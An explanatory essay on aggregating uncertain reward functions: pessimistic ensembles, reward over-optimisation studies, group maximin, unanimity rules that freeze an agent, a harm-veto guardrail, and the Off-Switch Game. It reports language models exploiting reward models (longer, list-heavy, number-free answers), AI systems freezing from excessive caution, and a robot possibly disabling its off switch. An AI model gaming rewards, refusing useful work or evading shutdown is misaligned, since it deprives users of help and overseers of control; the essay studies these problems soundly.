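Hahami and colleagues derived both rules from a single formula in June 2026. They treat the reward of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a price for moving away from p, so the answer's effective reward is

r̃ = the minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p)

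KL(Q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from p that is zero only when the two are the same. The price is β, which has nothing to do with the β that measures a demonstrator's reliability. The minimum follows in three steps:

1. Let Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Compared with p, this distribution puts more weight on low rewards.
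2. By the definition of the divergence, E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) equals β · KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log C for every Q.
3. Only the first of these two terms depends on Q, and its lowest value is zero, when Q is Q\*. What remains is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is large, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula tends to the mean reward. When β is small, the lowest possible reward contributes far more to the expectation than any other, and the formula tends to the worst case. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

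r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β). Suppose one answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| β | Mean 2, deviation 1.5 | Mean 1.5, deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.49 |

The more certain answer scores higher when β is below 2, and the answer with the higher mean scores higher when β is above 2.

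Reinforcement learning from human feedback already has a similar coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving the language model away from the original model. Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to this coefficient for simplicity, so developers don't have to choose λ separately. A developer who lets the language model move further then also makes the reward more pessimistic. That seems sensible, since a model that moves further is more likely to produce answers that the reward models score inaccurately. But the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

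The mathematics does not require pessimism either. Hahami and colleagues also treat the choice of answer as Bayesian inference and obtain +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], under which uncertainty raises the effective reward. They use the pessimistic version because training tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

The exact pessimistic formula respects dominance, because raising any model's score never lowers the result. The Gaussian version can violate dominance, and its result can even fall below every score in the ensemble. With the assistant's credences and β = 1, action B has an exact effective reward of 0.61. The Gaussian version gives −2.12, although B is never worth less than −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a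 typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show which version trains better models.

### A robot that doubts its written reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment with pessimism, using reward functions that developers write by hand. Its premise is that a developer writes a reward function with particular environments in mind. The robot should therefore treat the written function as evidence about what the developer wants, and consider another function just as likely if it would have led to the same behaviour in those environments.

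The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with grass, dirt and a target. The developer wants the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so it contains no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. The test map is 5% lava. A robot that follows the written reward function literally may drive straight through it. A second robot samples reward functions from its posterior and plans for the worst of them. It goes around the lava because some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily.

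In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, some new cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot may go to one of these cells, while the cautious one heads for a target that both sensors recognise.

The cautious robot reliably avoided these errors when it had a separate input for each type of ground. In a harder test, it had only 50 raw measurements per cell and no input for lava, but it still avoided lava when the developer's reward function used those measurements directly. When the reward function instead used the output of a classifier whose only classes were grass, dirt and target, all the robots did worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

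Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that planning for the worst case requires a reference point. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions, and the developer happens to describe the second with inputs that are all zero. The second action is then worth zero under every reward function, so maximin picks it unless the first action is better under all of them. This is the default-keeping rule, except that nobody chose the second action as the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable because the zero point of such inputs is usually arbitrary.

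The results depended substantially on which of three reference points was used. Setting the value of the starting position to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the value of the average behaviour in training to zero worked best, probably because the test maps usually offered a similar route.

The robot was also much more robust in the tests when it looked for the worst reward function separately at each step rather than once for the whole route. The separate search is more cautious because it can combine one function's low reward for grass with another's low reward for lava, even if no single function in the sample gives both a low reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect it did better because their samples were small and approximate, so a single function rarely captured the worst case for every type of ground. If so, part of the benefit came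 from compensating for a poor sample of the posterior.

### Ensembles against over-optimisation

When a language model trains against a learned reward, its true performance often improves at first and then gets worse while the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues tested whether pessimism prevents it. To measure true performance cheaply, they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

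The experiments used the ensembles in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), reinforcement learning changes the language model itself in small steps. The baseline was the average result of using each of the five reward models alone.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the five scores achieved part of this gain, but with noisy labels it still led to over-optimisation, while the two pessimistic rules did not.

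Under PPO, both pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but they eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, training on the five reward models' average score increased the variance among their scores about 2.5-fold, while the variance penalty limited the increase to about 20%. This suggests that a language model trained on the average moves towards answers that only some of the reward models overrate.

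The gold model lets researchers measure over-optimisation precisely, but it is only a stand-in for human judges. Random label flips are also mild errors, because they do not favour any particular style of answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

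The 25 models were almost equally accurate on answers like those in their training data, but they disagreed much more on answers that one of them scored highly. On the first two tasks, two models with separate pretraining gave the highest score to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

A larger reward model then judged the selected summaries of Reddit posts against those of the original language model:

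| Reward used to pick the best summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The source of the ensemble's diversity mattered more than the rule for combining scores. The rules generally differed little, and the plain mean performed best or nearly so. The more pessimistic rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task, but overall Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score worked worse than the alternatives. Hahami and colleagues say this is because the minimum discards all the other information in the scores about the distribution.

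Eisenstein and colleagues also had to give the models a common zero, because the minimum and median of their scores are meaningless without one. They added a small term to the training objective that pushes each model's scores for the two responses in a pair to sum to zero. Scale is less of a problem here, because the Bradley–Terry formula ties each gap between scores to a fixed probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, so models of the same raters' choices share a unit.

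### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which the trained language models exploited the reward models, none of which the ensembles prevented:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data, where raters showed no preference for lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the post.
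- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out most numbers, which made them harder to fault.

All five reward models in an ensemble gave high scores to such answers, so the average score was high and there was little disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from their training data. Training moves the language model's answers into those regions, where every reward model may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

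The choice of judge affects how often researchers detect that further training has made the answers worse. The larger reward model used as a judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Judging with a separate language model that was not trained on those data revealed more such cases.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses the problem by separating the errors that all judges share from those specific to one judge. In simplified form, reward model i gives answer y the score

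Rᵢ(y) = r(y) + c(y) + eᵢ(y)

where r is the true reward, c is the shared error and eᵢ is the model's own error. Averaging many models can shrink the individual errors but leaves c untouched. The difference between two models' scores is eᵢ − eⱼ, which does not contain c at all, so their disagreement contains no information about the shared error. If c is the same for every answer to a prompt, it does no harm, because it does not affect which answer wins. The harmful shared errors are those that favour some answers over others.

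For example, suppose a long, empty answer has a true reward of −1, but all five models overrate it by about 4, so its scores lie between 2.8 and 3.2. A good answer has a true reward of 2, and the models score it between 1.5 and 2.5. The empty answer has the higher mean, the higher minimum and the lower variance. It also dominates the good answer, since every model scores it higher, so a unanimity rule would wrongly choose it too.

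The reliability of a unanimous verdict therefore depends on how the models' errors are related. Suppose each of five models prefers the worse of two answers in 20% of comparisons. If the errors are independent, all five make the same mistake in about one comparison in 3,000. If a shared blind spot accounts for a quarter of each model's errors, all five are wrong together at least 5% of the time, and adding more models with the same blind spot does not bring the rate below 5%. Agreement is weak evidence that the models are right, although any disagreement about a pair shows that at least one of them is wrong.

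Pairwise correlations between models' errors do not determine how often all the models fail together, according to a 2026 result by Chen that *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites. Suppose two models each err half the time, independently of each other. If a third model errs exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If it instead errs exactly when one of the first two is right and the other is wrong, the three never fail together. Every pair of models has uncorrelated errors in both cases.

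The obvious remedy is a more diverse ensemble, but pretraining each member separately takes a lot of computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) treats even the memory and computation needed for ordinary ensembles as a drawback, and seeks to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to reduce these demands, such as giving one shared network several output layers or training a small set of extra weights for each member. It describes an earlier comparison in which the extra weights were more effective against this kind of exploitation. However, both methods share most of the network across members, which Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest is a main source of shared errors.

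Work from 2025 and 2026 has also moved away from taking the minimum of an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues mention methods that train a single reward model to be pessimistic, build pessimism into the language model's own training objective, or send uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. Using a judge this way can only catch errors that show up as uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* still summarises the evidence much as Eisenstein and colleagues did: ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when their members differ before reward training begins, but they don't remove errors that their members share.

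### Maximin over groups of raters

Reward models can also disagree because they describe different people's preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices must leave a gap between what a group gets and the best it could get. The lower bound on this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population falls.

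A film-review experiment illustrates the problem. A majority of simulated raters cares only that reviews are positive, while a minority cares only that they are short. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews but ignored length. The two groups' wishes hardly conflict. If two reviews are equally positive, the shorter one dominates, so even the unanimity ordering would have favoured it.

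Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort raters into groups by their choices, fit a reward model rᵤ to each group u, and look for the policy π that maximises

(the minimum over u of E_π[rᵤ]) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the original language model. They report improvements over single-reward training with two language models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a cheaper alternative, objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that several reward models are expensive to train.

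This rule is less strict than taking the minimum for each answer. Suppose the first group values a policy's answers to two prompts at 4 and 0, and the second values them at 0 and 4. Each group gets 2 on average, so the policy scores 2. Worst-case optimisation would score both answers 0. Averaging first lets a gain on one prompt offset a loss on another, which is reasonable if the same people use the system for both.

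Like any use of maximin, this rule needs a common zero and scale, and these are harder to choose for groups than for an ensemble. The Bradley–Terry unit measures how consistently a group's members choose, which may have little to do with how much they gain, so it does not solve the problem.

### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested a compromise between maximin and a plain sum for agents with several known objectives, all of which count. Their agents transform the value x of each objective and add up the results. The most successful transformation, which they call SFELLA, is

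f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Losses count for much more than gains of the same size. A gain of 3 adds 1.4 to the total, while a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. If the assistant's three reward functions were objectives of this kind, A would score 3.4, B 2.6 and doing nothing 0. The agent would choose A. If it could only choose between B and doing nothing, it would choose B, whereas an agent using strict maximin would not.

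Another of their transformations applies 1 − exp(−x) to gains as well as losses. It ranks options as Hahami and colleagues' formula does when β is 1 and all the functions have equal weight, because both rankings depend only on the sum of exp(−x) across the functions. A gain in one objective can add at most 1 to the total, so the agent almost ignores further gains once an objective is well above zero.

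Smith and colleagues tested the agents in small grid worlds where they had to finish a task without side effects, for example delivering bottles without dropping any. The main comparison was between SFELLA and an agent that first brings side effects within a fixed limit and only then pursues the task. After 5,000 practice runs, the two performed equally well in three of the four environments, though SFELLA often did better during learning. When the researchers multiplied the side-effect objective by factors from 0.01 to 100, SFELLA did better than the other agent in five of 16 cases and worse in two, and it performed poorly when the factor was 100. None of these factors would have changed the unanimity ordering.

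In a separate foraging test, Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an earlier agent whose gains had an upper limit. SFELLA collected more of a newly added resource, with very little reduction in the old ones.

The rival agent with the fixed limit had trouble in the world with breakable bottles because its random moves while exploring made every way of finishing the task look too likely to break a bottle. Sometimes it stopped making progress on deliveries after about 2,000 practice runs and caught up with SFELLA only after about 4,000, once it was making fewer random moves.

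## How unanimity leads to inaction

In experiments by Smith and colleagues, one agent stopped delivering bottles because every way of finishing the task looked too likely to break a bottle. An assistant that acts only on unanimous rankings can stop acting in a similar way, and even a single improbable reward function can cause this.

### One more reward function

Suppose the assistant starts to consider that Alice might dislike anyone acting for her without being asked. It adds a function r₄ for this possibility, with a credence of 0.01, and scales down the other credences so that all the credences still sum to 1.

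| Option | r₁ (0.495) | r₂ (0.297) | r₃ (0.198) | r₄ (0.01) | Expected value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 2.77 | −0.1 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 6 | −1 | −5 | 6.48 | −5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.88 | −0.1 | 7 |

A and C used to dominate N, but r₄ ranks both slightly below N, so nothing dominates N any more. The assistant therefore does nothing under the default-keeping rule, and also under maximin, because N has the highest minimum. Yet it is 99% confident that A is better than N by at least 1 unit, and has only 1% credence in r₄, which makes A worse by 0.1. Even if that credence were one in a billion and the loss were a millionth of a unit, r₄ would still block A.

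Expected value still favours B, and would do so unless r₄ were multiplied by more than about 77. Minimax regret also picks B, but would switch to A if r₄ were multiplied by more than 1.2, because B's largest regret would then exceed 6.

Maximality gives the assistant too much freedom. It may choose N, A or B, because no option dominates any of them. The rule excludes only C, which A still dominates. The same missing rankings that keep the assistant from ever acting under one rule let it do almost anything under this one.

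Reward functions like r₄ are hard to exclude. A Gaussian posterior always contains some, and any function that penalises interference itself will rank every action below doing nothing.

### When almost everything is permitted

The fullest discussion of permissiveness is about people who want to do as much good as possible for everybody, counting all the effects of their actions, however distant. Philosophers call their difficulty in predicting those effects cluelessness. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises an argument that such people have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. It uses unanimity over beliefs, so one action counts as better only if it has a higher expected value under every probability distribution that the evidence allows. The argument has three premises:

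1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding is that coarse, partly because they have never thought of many of the possibilities that matter.

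Some critics reply that the unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that ignorance of the direction does not make the two sides exactly equal. If they were, discovering one more possible effect would tip the balance. Other critics hold that people's hunches about total consequences are at least slightly better than chance, enough to favour one action. DiGiovanni sees no direct evidence for this, and suspects that hunches may depend on which possibilities occur to people.

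The argument could apply too broadly, because people also understand everyday decisions incompletely. DiGiovanni tests whether a comparison changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. It usually doesn't when booking a flight, but it does when trying to improve the whole future. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) looks for the point where comparisons start to depend on these choices. He starts with a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe and adds uncertainties one at a time. If a preference is still justified once the case is as uncertain as some real decision, the third premise is too strong.

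Doing nothing is as hard to rank as everything else, so the conclusion does not favour inaction. DiGiovanni holds that other norms, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people. Developers could similarly give an AI system separate rules for cases where its reward functions disagree, but those rules would then determine most of its decisions.

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026) won first prize in the Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of the argument. Suppose somebody is so unsure about a claim X that the permitted probabilities run from below 1% to above 99%. They can save 100 people if X is true, save 100 people if X is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet dominates the certain rescue, because each saves less than one person on average at one end of the range. With only these three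 options, maximality therefore permits the certain rescue. But choosing between the bets by tossing a fair coin saves 50 people on average whatever the probability of X, so it dominates the certain rescue.

This is a case of the general result that, for any option that is never best, some mixture of options dominates it. Thornley therefore proposes choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one of the permitted distributions, such as the distribution a person would give if forced to guess. In practice, this comes close to maximising expected value.

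It is harder to say which real actions the proposal excludes. Thornley's example was a 5 dollar donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He argued that no amount of reflection would make it better than both a 4.99 dollar donation and a 5.01 dollar donation. A reader pointed out that the three donations might be tied for best, and Thornley accepted that his test does not work as stated.

The proposal would not help the assistant either. It permits the same three options as maximality, because N is uniquely best under r₄, A under r₃ and B under r₁. If the assistant used r₁ for one decision and r₃ for the next, it could also exchange A+, the slightly improved version of A, for B and then B for A, and end up worse off under r₁, r₂ and r₃. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, considers being best under one distribution very thin support. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports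 his example of staying at a relatively responsible AI company, which may be best under one distribution and terrible under another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, would replace the yes-or-no verdict with degrees of preference. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of values by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The values of A run from −0.1 to 4, so its midpoint is 1.95 and its half-width is 2.05. N is always worth 0, so A is better than N to degree 1.95/2.05, or about 0.95. B is better than N to degree 0.33. This measure is far less sensitive than a yes-or-no verdict to the small negative value r₄ gives A, but it needs a common scale. Multiplying r₄ by more than 2 would put B below N.

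Clifton's main doubt is that the ranges are too vague to give even a clear degree of preference. He also objects that the measure violates independence. For example, an option worth (3, 0, 0) has a midpoint of 1.5 and beats one worth (1, 1, 1), which has a midpoint of 1. Adding the same background benefit of (0, 3, 0) to both gives (3, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 1), with midpoints of 1.5 and 2.5, so the second option now wins.

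The other second-prize essay defended a method called bottom-up bracketing. Under this method, one works out which option is better for each person affected, sets aside everybody for whom this is unclear, and combines the remaining answers. DiGiovanni, who was also a judge, liked that the essay began with the source of altruistic reasons and reasoned from there, though he found moments in people's lives a more plausible source than whole people. He also doubted that the method would settle much. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is still unclear how these effects balance out.

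Aldred and Tremlett report that the competition received 76 essays, none of which significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own argument, so this result is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### A veto for plausible harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a form of unanimity only to harm. Its guardrail rejects an AI system's proposed action if any plausible theory of the world gives that action too high a probability of causing harm. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. If even the most worried member considers an action safe enough, so does the member who is right.

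To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is there, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the developers accept a 10% risk of excluding it (δ = 0.1), α must be below 0.001 for the guarantee to hold. A threshold that low also admits many other improbable theories, which makes the guardrail more likely to reject every action.

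The same test can choose which reward functions the assistant consults before it applies the default-keeping rule:

| α | Functions consulted | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | All four | N |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.2 | r₁, r₂ and r₃ | A |
| Above 0.2 | r₁, and r₂ if α is at most 0.375 | B |

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. If the reward in any step exceeds a fixed limit, an explosion ends the episode. The agent seeks high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

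With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. Explosions were rare, but the agent earned little, even when the permitted probability of harm was fairly high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm across all the theories. The agent sometimes earned less and caused more explosions than it did with the simpler guardrail, and sometimes earned more and caused fewer.

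Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful.

### When doing nothing does harm

In that experiment, if the guardrail rejected all ten actions, the episode ended and the agent lost only the rewards it might have earned. Outside the experiment, doing nothing can be the most harmful choice. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an AI system diverts it towards one. If the veto covers only actions, the system must let the five die, because every theory predicts that diverting the trolley will kill somebody. If the veto also covers inaction, it rules out both choices.

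The guardrail could instead count only harm beyond what inaction would cause. Diverting the trolley would then be acceptable, because it reduces the number of deaths by four. But if the trolley's brakes are about to work under one plausible theory, diverting it causes a death under that theory that would not otherwise have happened, so the veto applies again. The rule still favours inaction whenever acting is worse than inaction under some theories and better under others.

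Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may be acceptable for early systems to freeze sometimes. People should not put such an AI in charge of a burning aeroplane, but it could still invent new technology and help design safer successors. This argument works as long as people can choose which tasks to give the system. It is less reassuring if the system already runs a hospital or an electricity grid, where freezing could cause an emergency.

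Byrnes also worries that if a system finds nothing safe enough to do, its programmers will probably lower the caution setting a little at a time until it does something useful. For the assistant, this means raising α until r₄ drops out and it chooses A. If they want more from it, they can raise α above 0.2, and it will choose B. This process never tests whether r₃ or r₄ is wrong. The functions drop out because they block actions the programmers want, although developers may have chosen a unanimity rule precisely to guard against the possibility that such functions are right.

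### Tolerating small losses

One fix is to ignore losses below a set size. Suppose the assistant may leave the default for any option that no function scores more than 0.2 below it. A and C qualify but B does not, so the assistant chooses A, which dominates C. This rule still excludes actions that score very badly under r₄, whereas a probability threshold would ignore r₄ altogether.

But the tolerance needs a unit, and r₄ has no natural one. Multiplying r₄'s values by 10 raises A's loss to 1 and blocks A again. The assistant could instead measure each loss as a share of the range of values under that function. A's loss is then 2% under r₄, while B's is 50% under r₃ and 100% under r₄, so a 5% tolerance permits A and blocks B. However, if the assistant could also do something worth −1,000 under every function, each range would be much wider, B's losses would shrink to 0.1% and 0.5%, and the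 tolerance would permit B too.

Another possibility is to measure losses in something every function values, such as Alice's money. If r₄ values a dollar at 0.05, A's loss is worth 2 dollars to her. This is easy to explain to Alice, but unlike the unanimity ordering, it assumes that a dollar matters equally under every function.

Small losses can also add up. If the assistant takes 100 actions that each lose 0.1 under r₄, the total loss is 10, twice the loss from B. Small risks added up in a similar way in Bengio and colleagues' experiment. Even with a guardrail that was given the true theory, explosions were frequent when it allowed a 10% chance of harm at each step. If every step carried that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be 93%. A limit on total losses prevents this buildup, although the assistant will freeze once it reaches the limit.

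### Mixing and bundling actions

A second repair still requires that no reward function score the choice below N, but it allows combinations of actions. Before r₄ was added, a fair coin toss between A and B dominated N. The coin toss had values of (7, 4, 0) and an expected value of 4.7, compared with 2.8 for A alone.

Mixing cannot help once r₄ is included, because A, B and C are all worth less than N under r₄, and so is every mixture of them. Thornley shows that no mixture can dominate an option that is uniquely best under one belief, and the same holds for reward functions. Mixing can therefore lead the assistant to abandon a default only if no reward function ranks that default first.

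Even when mixing works, it protects Alice only on average. If the coin selects B and r₃ is correct, she is worse off than if the assistant had done nothing. Thornley describes a more extreme case where a mixture dominates the default even though it will very likely produce an outcome that is worse than the default under every function. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose doing nothing is worth (0, 0) under two functions, and a mixture gives a 1% chance of (1000, −10), a 1% chance of (−10, 1000) and a 98% chance of (−1, −1). The mixture has an expected value of about 8.9 under both functions, but it will almost certainly leave Alice slightly worse off whichever function is right. Clifton dislikes being required to prefer such mixtures, partly because the agent may no longer prefer the outcome once it is known.

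Bundling combines actions instead of choosing among them at random. Suppose the assistant can give Alice an easy way to undo whatever it does. This feature is worth −0.2 under r₁ because it takes up some of her time, 0 under r₂ and r₃, and 0.3 under r₄. If its value can be added to A's, then A with this feature is worth (3.8, 2, 1, 0.2) and dominates doing nothing. Michael St. Jules, whom Thornley cites, similarly argues that a portfolio of charitable projects can be better than doing nothing on every worldview even if no single project is.

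The bundle makes up for the loss under r₄ without a coin toss, so the assistant doesn't have to stick to an unwelcome result. But this depends on a bundle's value being the sum of its actions' values. If r₄ also penalises the number of changes, the undo feature may make matters worse. The search can also be long, since 20 optional actions produce about a million possible bundles. When the functions belong to different people, the compensation must reach whoever loses, so an undo button for Alice doesn't compensate Bob.

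### Choosing a better default

The remaining repair changes what the assistant does when the functions disagree. Consider an AI system that controls the gates of a dam during heavy rain. One reward function gives more weight to damage upstream and the other to damage downstream:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Send no commands, so the gates stay shut | −50 | −40 |
| Follow the current schedule | −10 | −20 |
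| Release what the human operator would release | −20 | −10 |
| Follow a new plan | −5 | −25 |

If the default is to send no commands, all three alternatives dominate it, but none of them dominates another. The system will act, but unanimity does not determine how. If the default is the current schedule, nothing dominates it and the system keeps to the schedule. If the default is whatever the operator would do, the system does that. Unanimity therefore leaves the system too much freedom when the default is very bad, and makes a reasonable default hard to improve on.

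A null action is simple to define for a chatbot, which can decline to answer. For a system that is already controlling something, "do nothing" could mean switching off, sending no more commands or repeating the last command, and these can have very different effects. Developers who make inaction the default also accept whatever harm it allows.

Using the current policy as the default avoids sudden interruptions, and people have usually had time to discover its worst effects. But the system may then reduce harm the policy already does only if no reward function rates the change as worse. The policy may also become dangerous when conditions change, for example if it worked in ordinary weather and there is now a flood.

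One possible default is **what a human would have done**. This lets the system respond to a crisis, so it avoids the worst cases of freezing. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related remedy for excessive caution, in which a mentor shows the agent how to behave without causing harm. A system that defaults to the human's choice repeats the human's mistakes unless all its reward functions rank the same alternative higher. It also has to predict that choice, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations where its reward functions differ most. If it can't make the prediction, it needs another default or has to ask someone.

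## Asking or deferring when the reward functions disagree

The assistant cannot rank action B against doing nothing, but Alice can if one of the three original reward functions describes her. Suppose the assistant proposes B and lets her approve or refuse. She approves under r₁ and r₂ and refuses under r₃, so the proposal is worth 10, 6 and 0. It dominates both doing nothing and taking B without asking, which is worth 10, 6 and −1. If the assistant instead shows her the whole list, she picks B under r₁ and r₂ and A under r₃, for rewards of 10, 6 and 1. Showing her the list therefore dominates every option on it. Neither comparison requires credences or a common scale.

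Both results require that answering the question not lower Alice's reward. If answering lowers it by 0.1 under every function, proposing B is worth 9.9, 5.9 and −0.1. The last value is negative because under r₃ she spends time on the question and then refuses. Proposing B therefore no longer dominates doing nothing, and if B is the only alternative, an assistant with the default-keeping rule will neither take B nor ask about it. An assistant that maximizes expected value would still ask, because proposing B has an expected value of 6.7, compared with 6.6 for taking B without asking.

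### The value of deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this choice using expected values. A robot can act, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. This is a simple assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one utility function but only the person knows it.

Let G be the plan's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. A person who never errs lets the robot proceed exactly when G is positive, so deferring is worth the average of G or 0, whichever is higher. If the robot's belief about G is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this average is

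E[max(G, 0)] = μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, deferring is worth 1 × 0.691 + 2 × 0.352, or about 1.40. Acting is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. The extra 0.40 comes from the 31% chance that the plan is harmful, in which case the person stops it.

With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, deferring adds only 0.08, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 it adds 0.004. The value of deferring therefore shows how much the disagreement matters. Dominance over the support cannot distinguish these cases, because under any Gaussian belief neither the plan nor switching off dominates the other.

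Waiting for the person to decide helps the robot only if her choice depends on what the plan is worth to her. If lightning, rather than the person, might flip the switch, waiting gives the robot a random mixture of G and 0, which on average can't beat the better of acting and switching off.

### Human error and the cost of asking

Now suppose the person misjudges G by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a normal distribution. She will sometimes stop a good plan or approve a bad one. For the same belief about G, the value of deferring falls as her errors grow:

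| Standard deviation of her error | Value of deferring |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.94 |

The robot does better by acting without her once the standard deviation of her error exceeds about 3.3. Any reward lost by asking is subtracted from these values, so asking is worthwhile if the loss is less than 0.40 when she never errs, or less than 0.17 when her error has a standard deviation of 2.

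Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two actions. If π(G) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value G proceed, and π′ is its slope, the advantage is

σ² · E[π′(G)] − |μ| · P(correction)

A correction is when the person overrules what the robot would have done by itself. When her error has a standard deviation of 2, she does so 36% of the time. The first term, 0.53, measures how much more readily she approves better plans. The second term, 0.36, is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of 0.17.

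Their example of someone who should not have this power is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions are poor evidence of whether the drive is going well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot becomes less useful if developers make it very unsure about everything to keep it deferential. The robot is most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more plans to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn more only from the person's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

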